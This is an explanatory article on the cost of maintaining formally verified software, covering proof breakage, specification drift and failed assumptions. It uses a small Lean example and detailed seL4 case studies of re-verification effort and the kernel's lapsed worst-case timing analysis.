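# Maintenance Costs and Decay of Formal Specifications in Long-Lived Verified Systems

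## What a verified system consists of, and how its parts fall out of step

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written description of what it must do, usually with another program checking every step of the proof. The proof covers all possible inputs, whereas testing tries only some of them. Engineers have applied formal verification to compilers, cryptographic libraries, distributed systems and operating-system kernels. The seL4 kernel is the best documented of these projects.

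Programs keep changing after their proofs are finished. In 1979, the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification" (quoted in Donaldson, 2026). They argued that real programs need constant modification, and that nobody had reason to think a modified program would be easier to verify than the original. Verification has survived nonetheless, and *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, has compiled safety-critical flight control software. But reverifying modified programs is still a burden, and how heavy it is depends a good deal on which part of a verified system changes.

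### Five parts, in one small example

Those parts are the code, the specification, the proof, the tools that check the proof, and the assumptions behind it. Take a bank's function for withdrawing money. It receives a balance, a requested amount and a fee, and it must never leave a negative balance. In Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, code, specification and proof fit in a few lines:

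```
def withdraw (balance amount fee : Int) : Int :=
  if amount + fee ≤ balance then balance - (amount + fee) else balance

theorem never_negative (balance amount fee : Int) (h : 0 ≤ balance) :
    0 ≤ withdraw balance amount fee := by
  unfold withdraw
  split
  · omega
  · exact h
```

The first two lines are the code. The theorem statement is the **formal specification**, a precise mathematical description of what the system must do, written in a language a computer can process. Here it requires that for every balance, amount and fee, if the starting balance is at least zero, so is the result. The four lines after `by` are the **proof script**, the instructions the checking program follows to construct the proof. `unfold` replaces the function's name with its definition, `split` creates a case for each branch of the `if`, `omega` proves the first case by arithmetic, and `exact h` proves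 the second using the hypothesis `h`, that the starting balance was not negative.

Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and ACL2 are **proof assistants**, programs in which people or AI write proofs that a computer checks step by step. Verifiers such as Dafny and Viper instead use an **SMT solver** for most of the work. An SMT solver automatically decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, which lets it find proofs without a step-by-step script. In real systems, the proof is much longer than the rest. Donaldson notes that CompCert has 42,000 lines of Rocq, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define what programs in the various languages mean, and 32,000 are proof.

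The listing does not show the **verification assumptions**, which are the things a proof takes for granted. Suppose the bank's servers run a Java translation of `withdraw` that uses 64-bit numbers, whereas Lean's `Int` has no largest value. The bank then assumes that the translation is faithful and that no sum needs more than 64 bits. A large project can replace some such assumptions with a **refinement proof**, which shows that a more detailed description, such as C code, behaves only in ways a more abstract specification allows, but some assumptions always remain. Those listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include the correctness of the hardware, of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on ARM processors, and of about 1,200 lines of boot code.

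The seL4 project warns its readers that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", and `never_negative` is an example. A function that always returned zero would satisfy the theorem, even though it would empty every account it was used on. The theorem also allows a request for a negative amount to raise the balance. It does not prove that "no account is ever negative" is an **invariant** of the bank's system, meaning a property that holds in every state the system can reach and that every operation must preserve. That would also require proofs for transfers and standing orders.

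Even the people in charge of a big project can lose track of what they have stated. Brugger, Keusch and colleagues (2026), in *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects*, observe that a successful verifier run gives little indication of what the project has achieved, and they built a tool that traces each proved property back to the facts its proof used. In one of their examples, a short function that adds the numbers from 1 to n verifies successfully, but the trace shows that the proof relies on an unproved `assume` statement and does not use the stated requirement that n be at most 1,000.

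### Changes that break the proof

Suppose a programmer tidies the code by moving the `if` line into a helper function, which `withdraw` then calls. The program returns the same result for every input, but the proof fails because `unfold withdraw` now exposes only a call to the helper, leaving no `if` for `split` to work on. This is an example of **proof breakage**, in which the checker rejects a proof after a change, although it used to accept it. Adding the helper's name to the `unfold` line fixes this proof.

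Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how common this is. They derived 458 rewritten versions of 185 small Lean programs, verified in Lean that each version behaved exactly like its original, and reran the old proofs unchanged. For the 46 programs with a human-written proof, the average survival rate under structural changes such as extracting a helper was 4.3%. Yet adding a single identifier repaired 51 of the 54 failures where that edit was applicable. The 46 programs had a median length of one line, and Mandiga and Li say that they measured how often proofs break, not what maintenance costs.

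A new release of Lean can break the proof even if the code, the specification and the script stay the same. If `split` produces the two cases in the opposite order in the new release, the line `exact h` applies to the case that requires showing that the balance minus the amount and fee is not negative. The hypothesis `h` does not establish that, so Lean rejects the unchanged file.

The release is invented, but people who maintain proofs are familiar with this kind of failure. *Proof Robustness in ACL2* (Smith, 2021) lists changes to definitions, libraries of reasoning rules, supporting tools and the proof assistant itself among the causes of broken proofs. It also warns against attaching hints to numbered subgoals, such as "Subgoal 2.3.4", because the numbering shifts when the prover changes. A renamed function usually produces a clear error message, but the cause of a failure is harder to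 find when the prover takes a different path than before. Proofs that use SMT solvers can also suffer from **proof instability**, in which an automatic proof succeeds or fails depending on changes that do not alter its meaning, such as renamed variables.

**Proof repair** means changing a proof so that the checker accepts it again after the code, the specification or the tools have changed. Researchers often reserve the term for automatic methods, as *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2020) does, but people also repair proofs by hand. Repair is manageable because the failure is visible. Under **continuous integration**, which automatically rebuilds and rechecks a project each time someone changes it, both the refactoring and the new Lean release would show up as errors, probably within hours. In Smith's two decades of experience with ACL2, keeping a maintained proof working is usually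 easy, but reviving an abandoned one after years of changes can be very hard.

### Changes that pass the check

Next, the bank decides that customers may overdraw by up to 500. If a programmer edits `withdraw` to allow this, Lean rejects the theorem, and somebody has to decide what the specification should now be. A quicker way to ship the feature is to have the calling code add 500 to the balance before it calls `withdraw` and subtract 500 from the result. An account holding 100 can then pay out 300 and end at −200. The verified function has not changed, `never_negative` is still true of it, and the nightly build passes.

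This is **specification drift**, in which the specification, without any check failing, stops matching the code or what users now need. It would have happened even without the workaround, because `withdraw` would still have refused withdrawals that the bank had promised its customers, and the proof that it did so would still have been valid.

One real example is the proof of a garbage collector, the part of a programming language's machinery that reclaims unused memory. The original proof relied on the invariant that no older object in memory points to a younger one, which was true as long as programs never modified an object after creating it. The invariant became false when the developers extended the collector to programs that do modify objects. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, points out that keeping it would have made the proof easier but excluded the memory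 states the extension was meant to handle. The replacement invariant allows pointers from old objects to young ones, provided the collector has recorded each of them. After Rocq had accepted the main theorem, an audit found that a premise in the chain connecting the C code to that theorem still used the old condition.

*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes bugs in the specifications of code that had passed verification. Some of these bugs persisted for years. In one case, a faulty stand-in for another function hid a mistake in the specification.

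In the last change, `withdraw` moves to payment terminals with 32-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Someone asks to withdraw that many cents from an account holding 100, with a fee of 1. The sum of amount and fee is one too large, so it wraps round to −2,147,483,648. This is less than 100, so the test succeeds, and the new balance is −2,147,483,548. Lean still accepts the proof, because the proof concerns numbers without a limit. The assumption about number size is now false, so the guarantee no longer holds.

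A very similar problem occurred in a textbook binary search, a method of finding an item in a sorted list, which Jon Bentley published in the 1980s with a proof that it was correct. The algorithm computes a midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum, and the sum overflows once a list has about a billion entries. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) says that lists of that size were inconceivable at the time. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bentley wrote his proof for human readers, but a proof assistant would also have accepted it if the positions had been modeled as unlimited integers.

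Verified code usually calls, and is called by, unverified code, and a change to that code can falsify an assumption just as a hardware change such as a smaller number format can. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) reports, from interviews with 30 practitioners, that teams mostly validate such assumptions informally, through reviews and tests. It also notes that verification tools cannot detect when a change violates one.

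The overdraft and the 32-bit terminals call for different remedies. After drift, somebody has to write a new specification and prove that the code meets it. A false assumption may need no new proof if people can change the environment so that the assumption holds again. If the terminals rejected every request above some modest limit (and every negative one), the old theorem would apply to them as it did to the servers.

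### Why a proof does not wear out

*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) considers the objection that software cannot age because it is mathematics, and a theorem correct 200 years ago will be correct tomorrow. Parnas replies that this is true but not really relevant, and the same reply applies to proofs. For `withdraw`, Lean has proved that *if* the running program behaves like the one in the file, and *if* its numbers behave like unlimited integers, *then* a withdrawal from a non-negative balance leaves a non-negative balance. This conditional will always be true, but whether it applies to a particular bank depends on facts about translations, terminals and overdraft policy, and those facts change.

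Parnas distinguishes two causes of ageing. One is that owners fail to adapt a product to changing needs, as when the bank ignores its new overdraft policy. The other, which he calls "ignorant surgery", is that people who do not understand the original design change the product in ways that invalidate the concept behind it, as when the programmer adds 500 before the call. A proof protects against ignorant surgery only inside the part of the system it covers.

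Continuous integration rechecks the conditional every night, but it does not check whether either "if" holds or whether the bank still wants the conclusion. This matters most when somebody offers the proof as evidence, for example in a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case depends on the conclusion being true of the system in service, and a passing build supports only the conditional.

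Breakage mainly creates work for maintainers, and it becomes a risk when they stop repairing it. Smith mentions that, very rarely, maintainers give up on a failing proof and remove it from the test suite, which then no longer checks that property.

### What records exist, and of which projects

Evidence on maintenance costs and decay comes in four main forms. Some teams publish effort counts in **person-months** or **person-years**, the work one person does in a month or a year. Version histories record each edit to a proof, but not how long it took. Release notes for a proof assistant describe which old proofs a new version is likely to break. In bug studies, researchers search verified systems for errors that the proofs did not rule out.

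Breakage is recorded in effort counts, version histories and release notes because somebody had to fix it. Drift and false assumptions leave no record until someone discovers them, so we know about them largely from audits and bug studies, which can count only what the investigators found. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified research prototypes and found 16 bugs, of which two were in specifications, three in the verification tools and eleven in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two of the tool bugs could lead the checker to pass an incorrect program. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves in more than eight months of searching. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022)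 reports a similar pattern, with bugs in the specification and in trusted but unverified parts, most of them in the final stage that prints assembly instructions. These results support the proofs within their scope and suggest where to look for decay, but neither paper reports how many of the bugs came from later changes rather than being there from the start.

The larger weakness of the evidence is survivorship bias. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) reviewed formally verified systems in detail, but only ones that had been deployed. *New preprint* (Meyer, 2025) puts the number of systems at 32. The interviews by Brugger and colleagues have a related bias, because the researchers recruited mainly through professional contacts, and 17 of the 30 participants help to develop verification tools that they use. Even in this well-disposed group, 12 of the 29 people whose interviews entered the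 analysis raised proof maintenance as an open problem, and the common advice was to verify "frozen" code that no longer changes much. If teams follow that advice, the systems with surviving proofs are also the ones that needed the least upkeep. A project that dropped its proofs because they cost too much to maintain has little reason to publish those costs, so the known figures probably understate, by an unknown amount, what maintenance would cost for an ordinary, fast-changing program.

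## The seL4 kernel: the cost of proving it again after each change

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs on top of it. The verification team completed the main proof in July 2009 and has kept it current ever since, through new features and new processors. For part of that time the team also counted its hours. Most of the figures come from *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014), in which the team describes its own work. It knew of no other proof of that size that anyone had kept current.

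### The layers of the proof

The proof links several descriptions of the same kernel at different levels of detail. The most general is the abstract specification, about 4,900 lines of Isabelle that define what users of the kernel can observe. It leaves many choices open. For example, it lets the scheduler switch to any thread (a sequence of instructions that the processor can run and pause) that is ready to run, or to an idle one. The executable specification settles such choices by fixing data structures and algorithms. The developers wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which a tool translates into Isabelle. They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, which gave them more room to optimize, and a compiler turns the C into the binary that the processor executes.

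The design proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the code proof shows that the C code refines the executable specification. An automatic tool then uses SMT solvers to check that the binary behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The security theorems sit above the abstract specification and establish that, without authorization, a program cannot change data (integrity), learn data (confidentiality) or take resources away from others (availability).

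A change spreads from one level to the next only if the next level describes what changed. For example, programs on seL4 constantly send each other messages through the kernel, so the developers added the fastpath, a short, heavily optimized route for the most common kind of message. It does exactly what the ordinary route does, only faster. The version history in *L4.verified 3 years later* (Klein, 2012) shows the fastpath as a jump in the C code with little effect on the specification or the design. The extra work was mainly in the code proof. The security theorems were unaffected because they concern the abstract specification.

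Refinement also reduces the work needed to prove new theorems. Once someone has proved integrity for the abstract specification, it also holds for the C code. The abstract proof took 7.4 person-months, and Klein and colleagues estimate that proving integrity directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

Confidentiality does not carry over so easily. If the specification lets the kernel switch to any ready thread, a kernel that chooses based on another program's secret still meets the specification, and an observer could infer the secret from the schedule. To prove confidentiality, the team therefore had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and update the correctness proofs to match. In the C code, the security work changed only the scheduler, apart from one small edit for convenience.

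### The original effort and its growth

People often summarize the original verification as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Gernot Heiser, whose research group created seL4, objects to both numbers in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and reusable libraries, which leaves 11 for seL4. People wrote 165,000 of the 200,000 lines, and tools generated the rest. The 11 person-years are still five times the 2.2 spent on the kernel's design, prototype and C code combined.

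The design proof took eight of the 11 person-years, and the code proof took less than three. About 80% of the effort on the design proof went into establishing invariants, and only 20% into showing that the two specifications correspond. This split matters for maintenance because the changes that take the most work to re-prove are those that affect the invariants.

The proof has since grown much faster than the kernel. Klein and colleagues counted 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications in 2014. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reported over 600,000 lines of proof script, including proofs about some components that run on top of the kernel. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) gave a million, and *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) gives well over a million. Meanwhile, the kernel grew from about 8,500 lines of C to between 10,000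 and 12,000.

This growth includes new results as well as maintenance. In 2009 the team had proved one theorem, functional correctness, for one processor architecture. By 2021 it had added the security theorems, the link to the binary, and versions for three architectures. None of the line counts separates new proofs from repairs to old ones, so the work required by a change has to be estimated from individual cases.

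### What individual changes cost

The team uses continuous integration to find which proofs a change has broken. Klein and colleagues say they cannot quantify in general how much work it takes to repair them, but their examples range from days to years.

| Change | Extent | Time to write | Time to prove again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | a few lines in some cases | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
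| System call that batches existing calls | one new call | 1 day | under 0.25 person-months |
| Scheduler change for confidentiality | one part of the C code | not given separately | 1.8 person-months |
| Fastpath for common messages | new route in the C code | not given | 5 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | not given | about 1 person-year |
| Deterministic abstract specification | almost no C code | not applicable | 18.5 person-months |
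| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell changed, 37% added | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

The figures for the fastpath, the scheduler and the deterministic specification come from a week-by-week count of every contributor's work, and the others are rougher. The 1.8 person-months for the scheduler may also include some of the programming.

Local optimizations are the easiest changes to re-verify. They do not alter the kernel's observable behavior, and the team found that the proof effort was always low and roughly proportional to the size of the change. Sometimes the proof helped. In one case, programmers who knew the invariants cut an optimization from about 20 lines to one. The batching call also took little effort to verify, because it only runs a short, fixed sequence of existing kernel calls. A quarter of a person-month is about five working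 days.

The fastpath took one experienced engineer seven months of part-time work. Much of that effort was one-off, because the engineer had to extend the verification framework to handle this kind of optimization.

The team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces between the first and final versions of the kernel. The new proof work took 32% of the time the team had previously spent on all verification. Existing invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the additions introduced many new ones that every kernel operation had to preserve, including operations that had nothing to do with page tables.

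The most instructive case is the reply capability, which the developers introduced to make requests between programs faster. A capability in seL4 is an unforgeable token that gives its holder the right to use something, such as a piece of memory or a channel to another program. The kernel creates a reply capability when a message arrives, lets the receiver use it once to answer, and then deletes it.

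Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many proofs depended on that. Now it could do both in the middle of sending a message. The team had to prove the old safety conditions along many new paths through the code, and some of the conditions were false there. The team therefore wrote special-case proofs and changed some invariants, each of which it had to prove again for the whole kernel. The work took about one person-year, which Klein and colleagues give as 17% of the original proof effort.

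That percentage and the 32% for the interrupt work both imply a base of roughly five to six person-years. The base is presumably the effort spent up to the time of each change, since one person-year is only 9% of the final 11.

### Why the number of changed lines predicts so little

Small changes to seL4's code can require a lot of proof work. The deterministic specification took more than three times as much proof effort as the fastpath, although it changed almost no C code. Reply capabilities changed less than 5% of the code but took at least half as much effort as a change that added 37%.

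In a hypothetical kernel with 50 operations and 40 invariants, every operation must preserve every invariant, so the proof has to cover 2,000 cases, though a real proof can handle many of them automatically. Rewriting one operation means re-proving at most 40 cases, and adding one creates 40 new cases. Adding an invariant creates 50 new cases, spread over the whole kernel. Changing an invariant means re-proving its 50 existing cases, along with any other proof that relied on the old version.

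The effort of re-verifying the kernel therefore depends on how many invariants a change disturbs and how many operations those invariants involve, rather than on how many lines of code change. Klein and colleagues add that a localized change takes less effort to re-verify, but that changes are hard to localize in a microkernel because its parts depend heavily on one another. They also note that a UCLA team that tried to verify a Unix kernel in the late 1970s found that reasoning about invariants dominated its effort.

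People can't reliably predict how much work it will take to prove seL4 again after a change. Gerwin Klein (2015), who helped lead the verification, called such predictions "a bit of a black art" in a message to the seL4 mailing list. He wrote that many cases are easy to predict, but a change to something central might invalidate much of the proof.

Verification also saves some maintenance work. According to Klein and colleagues, fixing implementation bugs, a frequent kind of change in ordinary software, is no longer needed after verification. Earlier use and testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144. The team fixed these before the proof was complete, whereas the owners of an unverified kernel keep fixing bugs for as long as people use it. A fair comparison would subtract this saved work from the work of maintaining the proof, but the team does not estimate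 the saving.

The saving applies only to code that the proof covers. The 2026 release of seL4 17.0.0, announced in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, fixed problems in unverified configurations of the kernel and followed an audit of unproved code in verified configurations. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of the problems.

### How proof size grows with the specification

If cost depends on how operations and invariants combine, it should rise faster than the size of the system. For example, if the imaginary kernel grows by 10%, to 55 operations and 44 invariants, the number of questions rises by 21%, from 2,000 to 2,420.

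In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas (the intermediate theorems from which a large proof is built), with about 215,000 lines of proof script, from seL4 and other Isabelle projects. They found that the size of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved.

Heiser applies the relation to whole systems. For a specification of *S* lines and a proof of *P* lines, *P* = *c* × *S*², where *c* is a constant. For seL4, *S* was 4,900 and *P* was 165,000, an average of 34 lines of proof for each line of specification. Adding 490 lines, or 10%, to the specification would increase the predicted proof to 1.21 × 165,000, or about 200,000 lines. That is about 35,000 more lines of proof, or 71 for each new line of specification, twice the average. Under this rule, each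 new feature requires more proof than the previous one of the same size.

It is less clear how far the rule can be trusted for whole systems, because Matichuk and colleagues measured individual lemmas. Heiser's post gives sizes for two other systems verified with proof assistants. Scaled down from seL4, the rule predicts about 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, which has a 1,700-line specification, and the actual proof has 24,000. For CertiKOS, which has a 1,400-line specification, the rule predicts about 13,000 lines, and the actual proof has 95,000. Heiser warns against reading much into so few systems.

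Lines of proof are also an imperfect measure of effort. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) studied proof productivity in the seL4 projects and discuss the limitations of using lines of proof to measure size.

Heiser argues more firmly that the ratio of proof to code, which researchers often quote to show that their method is efficient, means very little. For example, proving that a sorting function's output is in order is fairly easy. Proving that the output also contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, takes a longer specification and a much longer proof, even though the code is identical.

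The usual way to control this growth is to divide a system into modules. In Heiser's calculation, *k* equal modules with specifications of *S*/*k* lines each need proofs proportional to (*S*/*k*)², so the total is proportional to *S*²/*k*. Splitting the 4,900 lines into five independent modules would cut the proof from 165,000 lines to 33,000. Heiser calls this highly optimistic. The modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original, and somebody would have to prove that the modules work together.

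He thinks most of the saving is unattainable for seL4 itself. Designers of a microkernel move every separable function out of it, so almost everything left inside is connected to everything else. He expects modules to help with the software that runs on top of seL4. His group's operating system, LionsOS, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines each, and seL4 isolates them from each other, so people can verify each one separately. Early attempts suggest that automatic tools can verify components of that size.

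This seems right to me for the invariants, but the kernel's maintainers did find one place where they could divide the proof.

### Dividing the proof by processor

The original project covered only one 32-bit ARM processor running on a single core. Its C code, Haskell prototype and specifications already separated processor-specific parts from general ones, as is normal in operating systems, but its proofs did not, because with only one processor nobody needed the distinction. Brecknell (2020) reports in *Adapting to demand* that when the team wanted to verify versions for 64-bit Intel and RISC-V processors as well, the proofs about threads and messages were entangled with proofs about ARM's page tables, the structures that determine which memory each program can reach.

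The team split the invariant proof files into a general part and a separate part for each processor. The general part now explicitly lists the assumptions made about any processor and contains the theorems proved from them. Each processor's part contains the proofs that those assumptions hold for that processor. All versions can therefore share many of the invariant proofs.

Splitting the proofs into shared and processor-specific parts has limits. Isabelle still has to recheck the shared proofs for every processor, and some differences between processors can't be confined to the processor-specific parts. Word size, for example, affects even the general data structures. A year later, Klein and Kolanski called the split effective but said that the team had used it for only part of the proof.

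Almost everything specific to a processor concerns virtual memory. RISC-V has very regular page tables, so the team could describe a search through them with a single recursive function, which made the proof go much faster. Brecknell hoped to reuse this description for Intel and then ARM, whose tables are less regular.

The Haskell prototype saved effort at first. The kernel took 2.2 person-years to develop, compared with the four that a standard estimating tool predicted, and Klein and colleagues recommend the method even to teams with no interest in verification. By 2020 nobody ran the prototype. The team kept it mainly because the executable specification was generated from it, and they spent time on proof details that existed only because of how the Haskell was written. Brecknell planned to remove it "eventually", but that means rebuilding the middle layer of the proof, so the team has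 kept doing a little extra work each year instead.

People outside the verification team propose many of the changes to the code. These changes often concern processors or features that the proof does not cover, so they should not affect it, but sometimes they do. Klein and Kolanski describe a test on GitHub that lets developers check for such effects themselves. Continuous integration also records which version of the proof applies to which version of the code. Without that record, a user could easily pair a proof with a kernel version it does not apply to.

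### Three recent extensions

Klein and Kolanski warn that such boundaries help only with changes their designers foresaw. A change that crosses these boundaries can take a lot of work. Their examples are multicore support and the mixed-criticality (MCS) features.

MCS lets a system run safety-critical and less important tasks on the same processor by strictly limiting the time each can use. In Heiser's example, a network driver may run for two microseconds in every ten. Researchers published the design in 2018. Because it changes how the kernel accounts for time, it affects scheduling, messages and the interface that programs use.

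Work on the MCS proof progressed as funding arrived. The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel, paid for the start of the code proof. *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* reports that a donation from a member company then paid for a framework of theorems covering about 500 C functions, and the Foundation sought more funding. In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the proof of functional correctness for MCS on RISC-V. The next step is to port the proof to 64-bit Arm. The Foundation describes the effort of verifying MCS, the largest change in seL4's history, as considerable but gives no figure.

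Also in 2026, Proofcraft finished the security proofs for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, by adding confidentiality to integrity and functional correctness. Security theorems take comparatively little work because they concern the abstract specification, but a new processor can still affect them. According to a talk summary in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), this version introduced two kinds of object that the security proofs had never covered: virtual processors for guest operating systems, and the state of the floating-point unit, which handles decimal arithmetic. The kernel loads the contents of both into physical registers, where they may remain after it switches to another program. A confidentiality proof has to rule out such leftover data, and the team needed new proof techniques to do so.

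The third extension is time protection. Programs share caches, the fast memory that holds recently used data, so one program can learn what another has been doing by timing its own memory accesses. The existing confidentiality theorem does not cover such leaks. A kernel can prevent them by dividing some caches between programs, and by clearing others and waiting a fixed time whenever it switches between them.

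*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reports that the first plan for proving time protection broke many existing proofs about invariants, access control and information flow. Researchers had added a record of every memory address that the kernel touches to the abstract specification, together with checks on that record. More than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired others.

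The new plan leaves the checks to the C level. At the abstract level, the team instead proves as an invariant that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of permitted addresses. According to Sison's summary for the 2026 summit, this eliminated the main cause of the breakages. The proof of the invariant was still in progress in June 2026.

The 685 breakages resulted mostly from where the team had put the new checks, and another design for the same property avoided them. The count is also a poor measure of effort, because repairs vary so much in difficulty and Sison does not convert it into person-months. The plan had other problems, such as C code that touches addresses with no counterpart in the abstract specification.

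### Who pays, and which changes get made

Governments have paid for much of this work. The Australian government funded NICTA, where researchers wrote the original proof, and the Australian Research Council has supported the work on time protection. Heiser names the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, as current supporters of seL4's verification. A German government agency is paying for the proof of a version that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Companies contribute through membership of the Foundation, which is also funding an extension of the tool that checks the binary.

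Klein wrote in 2015 that anyone who wanted a verified feature or processor version that the team had not planned would need to provide enough funding to make it worthwhile. He described updating the proof as significant work, but the team did not doubt that it could keep up.

In 2021, Klein and Kolanski concluded that high assurance "can be continually maintained" and is "commercially viable", and said they were betting their company, Proofcraft, on it. The first claim has strong support, because the proof is now 17 years old and covers far more than it did at the start. The second depends on what counts as commercial. Proofcraft sells verification, so its founders have an interest in the answer. The largest customers named in the record are governments. Heiser thinks an effort of this size "can only be justified for such a highly reusable artifact", and few programs have as many potential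 users as an operating-system kernel.

The effort of proof also discourages some changes. Developers try out new features on an experimental branch and talk to the verification team before moving one into the main kernel, because the move creates an obligation to verify it. Klein said in 2015 that some features had been on that branch for a while. Verification also affects the performance of the fastpath, the kernel's optimized code for delivering messages. In 2014 the verified version took 227 processor cycles to deliver a message, while the best unverified version took 188, about 17% fewer. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but noted that each further gain brings less benefit for the proof effort.

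Survivorship bias therefore also affects the figures for individual changes, because the team, according to Klein, tries to pick changes that are compatible with the way seL4 works. A team that had to accept whatever changes its customers or regulators asked for would probably meet cases like reply capabilities more often.

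## The seL4 kernel: guarantees that lapsed while the proof still passed

The seL4 kernel once had a guaranteed upper limit on its response time as well as a guarantee of correctness. Hard real-time systems, such as a car's brake controller, need such a limit because a late response counts as a failure. The Isabelle proofs cover what the kernel does but not how quickly it does it, so they still passed after the timing guarantee lapsed around 2017.

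### How to calculate a worst case

Worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis calculates an upper limit on how long a program can take to run. Measurement alone can't establish this limit, because the tests may have missed the slowest case. *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (Blackham, Shi and colleagues, 2011) mentions limits for RTLinux, a real-time version of Linux, that were based on measurements and later turned out to be invalid.

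Trustworthy Systems' *WCET*, a project page by the research group that created seL4, describes the usual steps for calculating worst-case execution time. A tool extracts a control-flow graph from the binary. The graph shows the program's basic blocks, stretches of instructions that always run from start to finish, and the possible jumps between them. For every loop without a fixed count, somebody supplies a loop bound, the largest number of times it can repeat. A model of the processor gives the maximum number of cycles each block can take, including time spent waiting for memory. The tool combines these into an integer linear program, an optimization problem with whole-number unknowns, and a solver finds the slowest path.

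Take an invented kernel operation that starts with block A, continues with either B or C, repeats block L up to eight times and ends with D. The blocks take at most 10, 50, 20, 5 and 10 cycles. If *a*, *b*, *c*, *l* and *d* are the number of times each block runs, the solver maximizes

10*a* + 50*b* + 20*c* + 5*l* + 10*d*

subject to *a* = *d* = 1, *b* + *c* = 1 and *l* ≤ 8. The answer is 110 cycles, for a path through B and eight rounds of the loop.

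Suppose that B handles empty messages and the loop copies the words of a message. No real run can include both, so the 110-cycle path is infeasible. An engineer who knows this can add the constraint *l* ≤ 8*c*, which allows the loop to run only after C and lowers the limit to 80 cycles. Without the constraint, the limit is still valid but higher than necessary. A loop bound that is too low is more serious. If the loop could repeat nine times, the operation could take 85 cycles, and the limit of 80 would be false.

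### The limits that seL4 had

Blackham and colleagues carried out the first complete analysis of this kind for a kernel that protects each program's memory from the others. They used an 800 MHz Arm Cortex-A8 processor and a modified version of Chronos, an academic WCET tool. The time a block takes depends on what is in the cache, which depends on the path the processor took to reach the block. The tool therefore analyzed each function separately for every place that calls it, which turned 2,384 blocks into more than 400,000. The resulting optimization problem had 2.3 million unknowns and took about four hours to solve.

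The researchers worked out the bounds of all 56 loops by hand. Their first estimate of the worst-case execution time was over 20 milliseconds, but it came from an infeasible path, so they added constraints until the slowest remaining path was feasible. Then they wrote test programs to trigger the worst cases on real hardware.

| Reason for entering the kernel | Computed limit | Slowest observed |
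|---|---|---|
| System call, any call allowed | 1,634.8 µs | 305.2 µs |
| System call, only messages and scheduling | 387.4 µs | 46.4 µs |
| Page fault | 175.5 µs | 18.9 µs |
| Interrupt | 104.7 µs | 13.1 µs |

seL4 ignores interrupts while it is working, except at a few chosen points. The slowest response to an interrupt is therefore the longest operation plus the time to deliver the interrupt, or about 1.74 milliseconds. In a system whose designer controls all the code and allows only the restricted calls, it is 0.49 milliseconds.

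The computed limits are five to ten times the observed times, and the true worst case lies between them. Much of the difference comes from cautious assumptions about the hardware. The Cortex-A8 discards randomly selected data from its 32 KiB cache, so a safe analysis has to treat the cache as if it held only 8 KiB. For another processor, the ARM11, Trustworthy Systems reports a limit about four times the worst observed time.

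The correctness proof made the timing analysis easier. For example, it had already established that the kernel never enters an infinite loop, so the researchers could ignore any such loops in the binary. The analysis also led the team to change the kernel. They replaced a scheduling optimization that was fast on average but very slow in the worst case, and added points where long operations can pause for interrupts. The team had not finished verifying these pause points when the paper appeared, so even in 2011 the timing limits and the finished correctness proof applied to slightly different kernels.

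The weakest part of the timing analysis was finding loop bounds and infeasible paths by hand. In *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS*, Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017) point out that the analysis has to use the binary, which lacks the information needed to find them. They proved these facts about the C code instead and carried them over to the binary with the tool that already checked it against the C. The result was seL4's most trustworthy timing analysis, but the team lost the ability to repeat it at about the same time.

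### Why nobody could repeat the analysis

*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) gives two causes. Chronos was no longer maintained even before the work based on it was finished. And when Arm introduced processors that execute instructions out of order, it stopped publishing instruction latencies, the number of cycles each instruction can take, even for its simpler in-order processors. Without those numbers there is no sound processor model. In the slides for their talk, Sillitoe and colleagues date the loss to about 2017.

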